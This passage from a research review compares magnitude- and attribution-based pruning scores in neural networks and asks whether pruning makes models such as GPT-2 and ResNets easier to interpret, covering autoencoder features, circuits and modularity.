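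These percentages depend on how the autoencoders start training. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons before and after pruning appear to use the same starting point, which could create matches by itself. The shared starting point might also explain why rare features survived more often than common ones, since training has fewer chances to change rare features. Features that survived were no more important than those that didn't, since removing either kind changed the model's predictions by almost the same amount.

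Wanda and SparseGPT estimate the change within one layer, not a part's contribution to the final output. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) comes closer to comparing magnitude with attribution, although it ranks the learned features of transcoders instead of weights. One method kept the features with the largest activations. Another multiplied each feature's change in activation between two versions of a prompt by its estimated effect on the output. On the task of identifying who receives an object, keeping 200 features per prompt gave a divergence from Gemma 2 2B's original predictions of 1.18 for activation size and 0.52 for attribution (lower is better).

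Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe each kept feature, and tested whether another model could use the description to write text that activated the feature. On a second task, with a budget of 50 features per prompt, the resulting clarity score was 0.71 to 0.77 for all four methods tested on Llama 3.2 1B. With a budget of 100 it fell to 0.60–0.64, so the highest-ranked features seem easier to describe. But the main clarity comparison leaves out ranking by activation size, so it does not show whether attribution selects clearer features than activation size does.

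### Critical, neutral and detrimental units

*C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) cuts each unit's outgoing connections in turn and uses a statistical test to check, for each class, whether the probability of the correct answer changes. A unit is neutral if no class shows a significant change. Otherwise, it is critical if the cut lowers the probability on average and detrimental if the cut raises it. C-SWAP works backward from the output and removes neutral and detrimental units as it goes, so each test takes earlier removals into account.

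In a vision transformer, 45% of the units were labeled critical, 32% neutral and 23% detrimental. These labels are approximate because, with ten classes and a 5% significance level, a unit with no real effect has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Bauvin and colleagues accept more false positives to keep units that matter for only one class.

They compared C-SWAP with other scores without any retraining, using the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of parameters removed:

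| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 65.6 | 18.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 |
| Magnitude | 26.0 | 24.0 |
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 |

Attribution was far better than magnitude on ResNet-18 and slightly worse on ResNet-50, where random pruning beat both. When Bauvin and colleagues ranked the units once by causal effect instead of retesting as they pruned, the result for ResNet-50 fell from 80.3 to 42.3. Much of C-SWAP's advantage on ResNet-50 therefore comes from retesting. The study measures accuracy, not how easy the pruned network is to interpret, and labeling a unit "critical" shows that it matters but not what it does.

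### Recovering a known mechanism

A stricter test starts from a mechanism researchers have already worked out. In GPT-2, a circuit of 26 attention heads identifies who receives an object. For example, it completes "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads suppress the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output. Gu and colleagues found that attribution patching wrongly removed the suppressing heads, among others, under heavy pruning.

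In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed heads or feed-forward neurons from GPT-2, chosen by magnitude or at random, without retraining the model. The original model preferred the correct name in 94.8% of the sentences. Removing the half of the heads with the smallest query weights deleted the name-mover heads and reduced accuracy to 45.7%, close to chance.

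Removing 30% of the neurons by magnitude left all 26 heads in place, but task accuracy fell to 17.7%. One name mover head directed 65% of its attention to the repeated name and only 5% to the correct one. Checking only that the heads were still there would have missed this. Perplexity was also misleading. It was lower for this model (75) than for one that had lost 30% of its heads at random (140), even though the second model was more accurate on the task (36.4%).

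Removing 30% of the neurons at random left task accuracy at 35.6%, higher than when 30% were removed by magnitude. This may not be a fair comparison of the scores, because magnitude pruning ranked neurons across the whole model, while random pruning removed the same share from every layer.

### Whether the computation becomes simpler

Zhang also tested whether pruning leads to smaller circuits. For each class, Zhang searched for a small set of activations that reproduced the network's decisions about that class with all others fixed at their means. The circuits had to be equally faithful, because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. On average, they contained 15.0% of the activations in the original network and between 15.6% and 15.9% after pruning with Wanda. Magnitude pruning enlarged them by 2.1 percentage points.

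The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in language models they had trained with sparse weights. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, while pruning afterwards only removes weights from a computation that is already organised.

A second experiment, without retraining, tested whether each class's circuit contained the weights that the class depends on. Zhang removed 70% of the weights with Wanda and then restored some of those inside a class's original circuit. This reversed 93% of the damage to the classes' probabilities. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random places reversed at most 42%. Choosing which weights to restore by their importance scores for the class, including gradient scores,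 reversed at most 65%.

The weights did become more modular, dividing more cleanly into groups with few strong connections between them. Zhang's modularity measure rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% pruning and to 1.03 at 90%. But modularity depends on how a network is parameterized. In version A of the example network, suppose x1 and unit 1 form one group. The connection inside the group has weight 2 and the one leaving it has weight 0.1, so 5% of the group's total weight leaves it. Rescaling unit 1 so that these weights become 0.2 and 1 raises that share to 83% without changing the network's function. Measures of readability therefore need the same invariance tests as importance scores.

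### The comparison that is still missing

A study could best show which score makes the pruned network easier to interpret by comparing magnitude with attribution, taking measurements before any retraining, and repeating them on an equivalent version of the network. The table shows which of these steps each study takes.

| Study | Rankings compared | Retraining before measurement | What it measured |
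|---|---|---|---|
| von Rad and Seuffert | Magnitude, random | Mostly | Predictability of units |
| Suwal and colleagues | Magnitude only | Yes | Saliency maps, concepts |
| Cassano and colleagues | Magnitude only | Yes | Saliency maps, distorted images |
| Bauvin and colleagues | Magnitude, attribution, causal tests | No | Accuracy only |
| Gupte and colleagues | Magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT | No | Existing autoencoders |
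| Borobia and colleagues | Magnitude, Wanda | No | New and existing autoencoders |
| Chen and colleagues | Activation size, attribution | No | Fidelity, feature descriptions |
| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | Magnitude, random | No | Known circuits |
| Zhang | Magnitude, Wanda; gradients for restoring weights | Yes, except when restoring weights | Units, maps, circuits, modularity |

None of these studies tests a function-preserving change, so none meets all three conditions. The omission matters for the GPT-2 experiment, which scores each head by the norm of its query weights. Kim's rescaling of queries and keys can change that norm freely without affecting the model's predictions. Magnitude pruning could therefore delete every name mover in one version of GPT-2 and keep them all in another that makes the same predictions.
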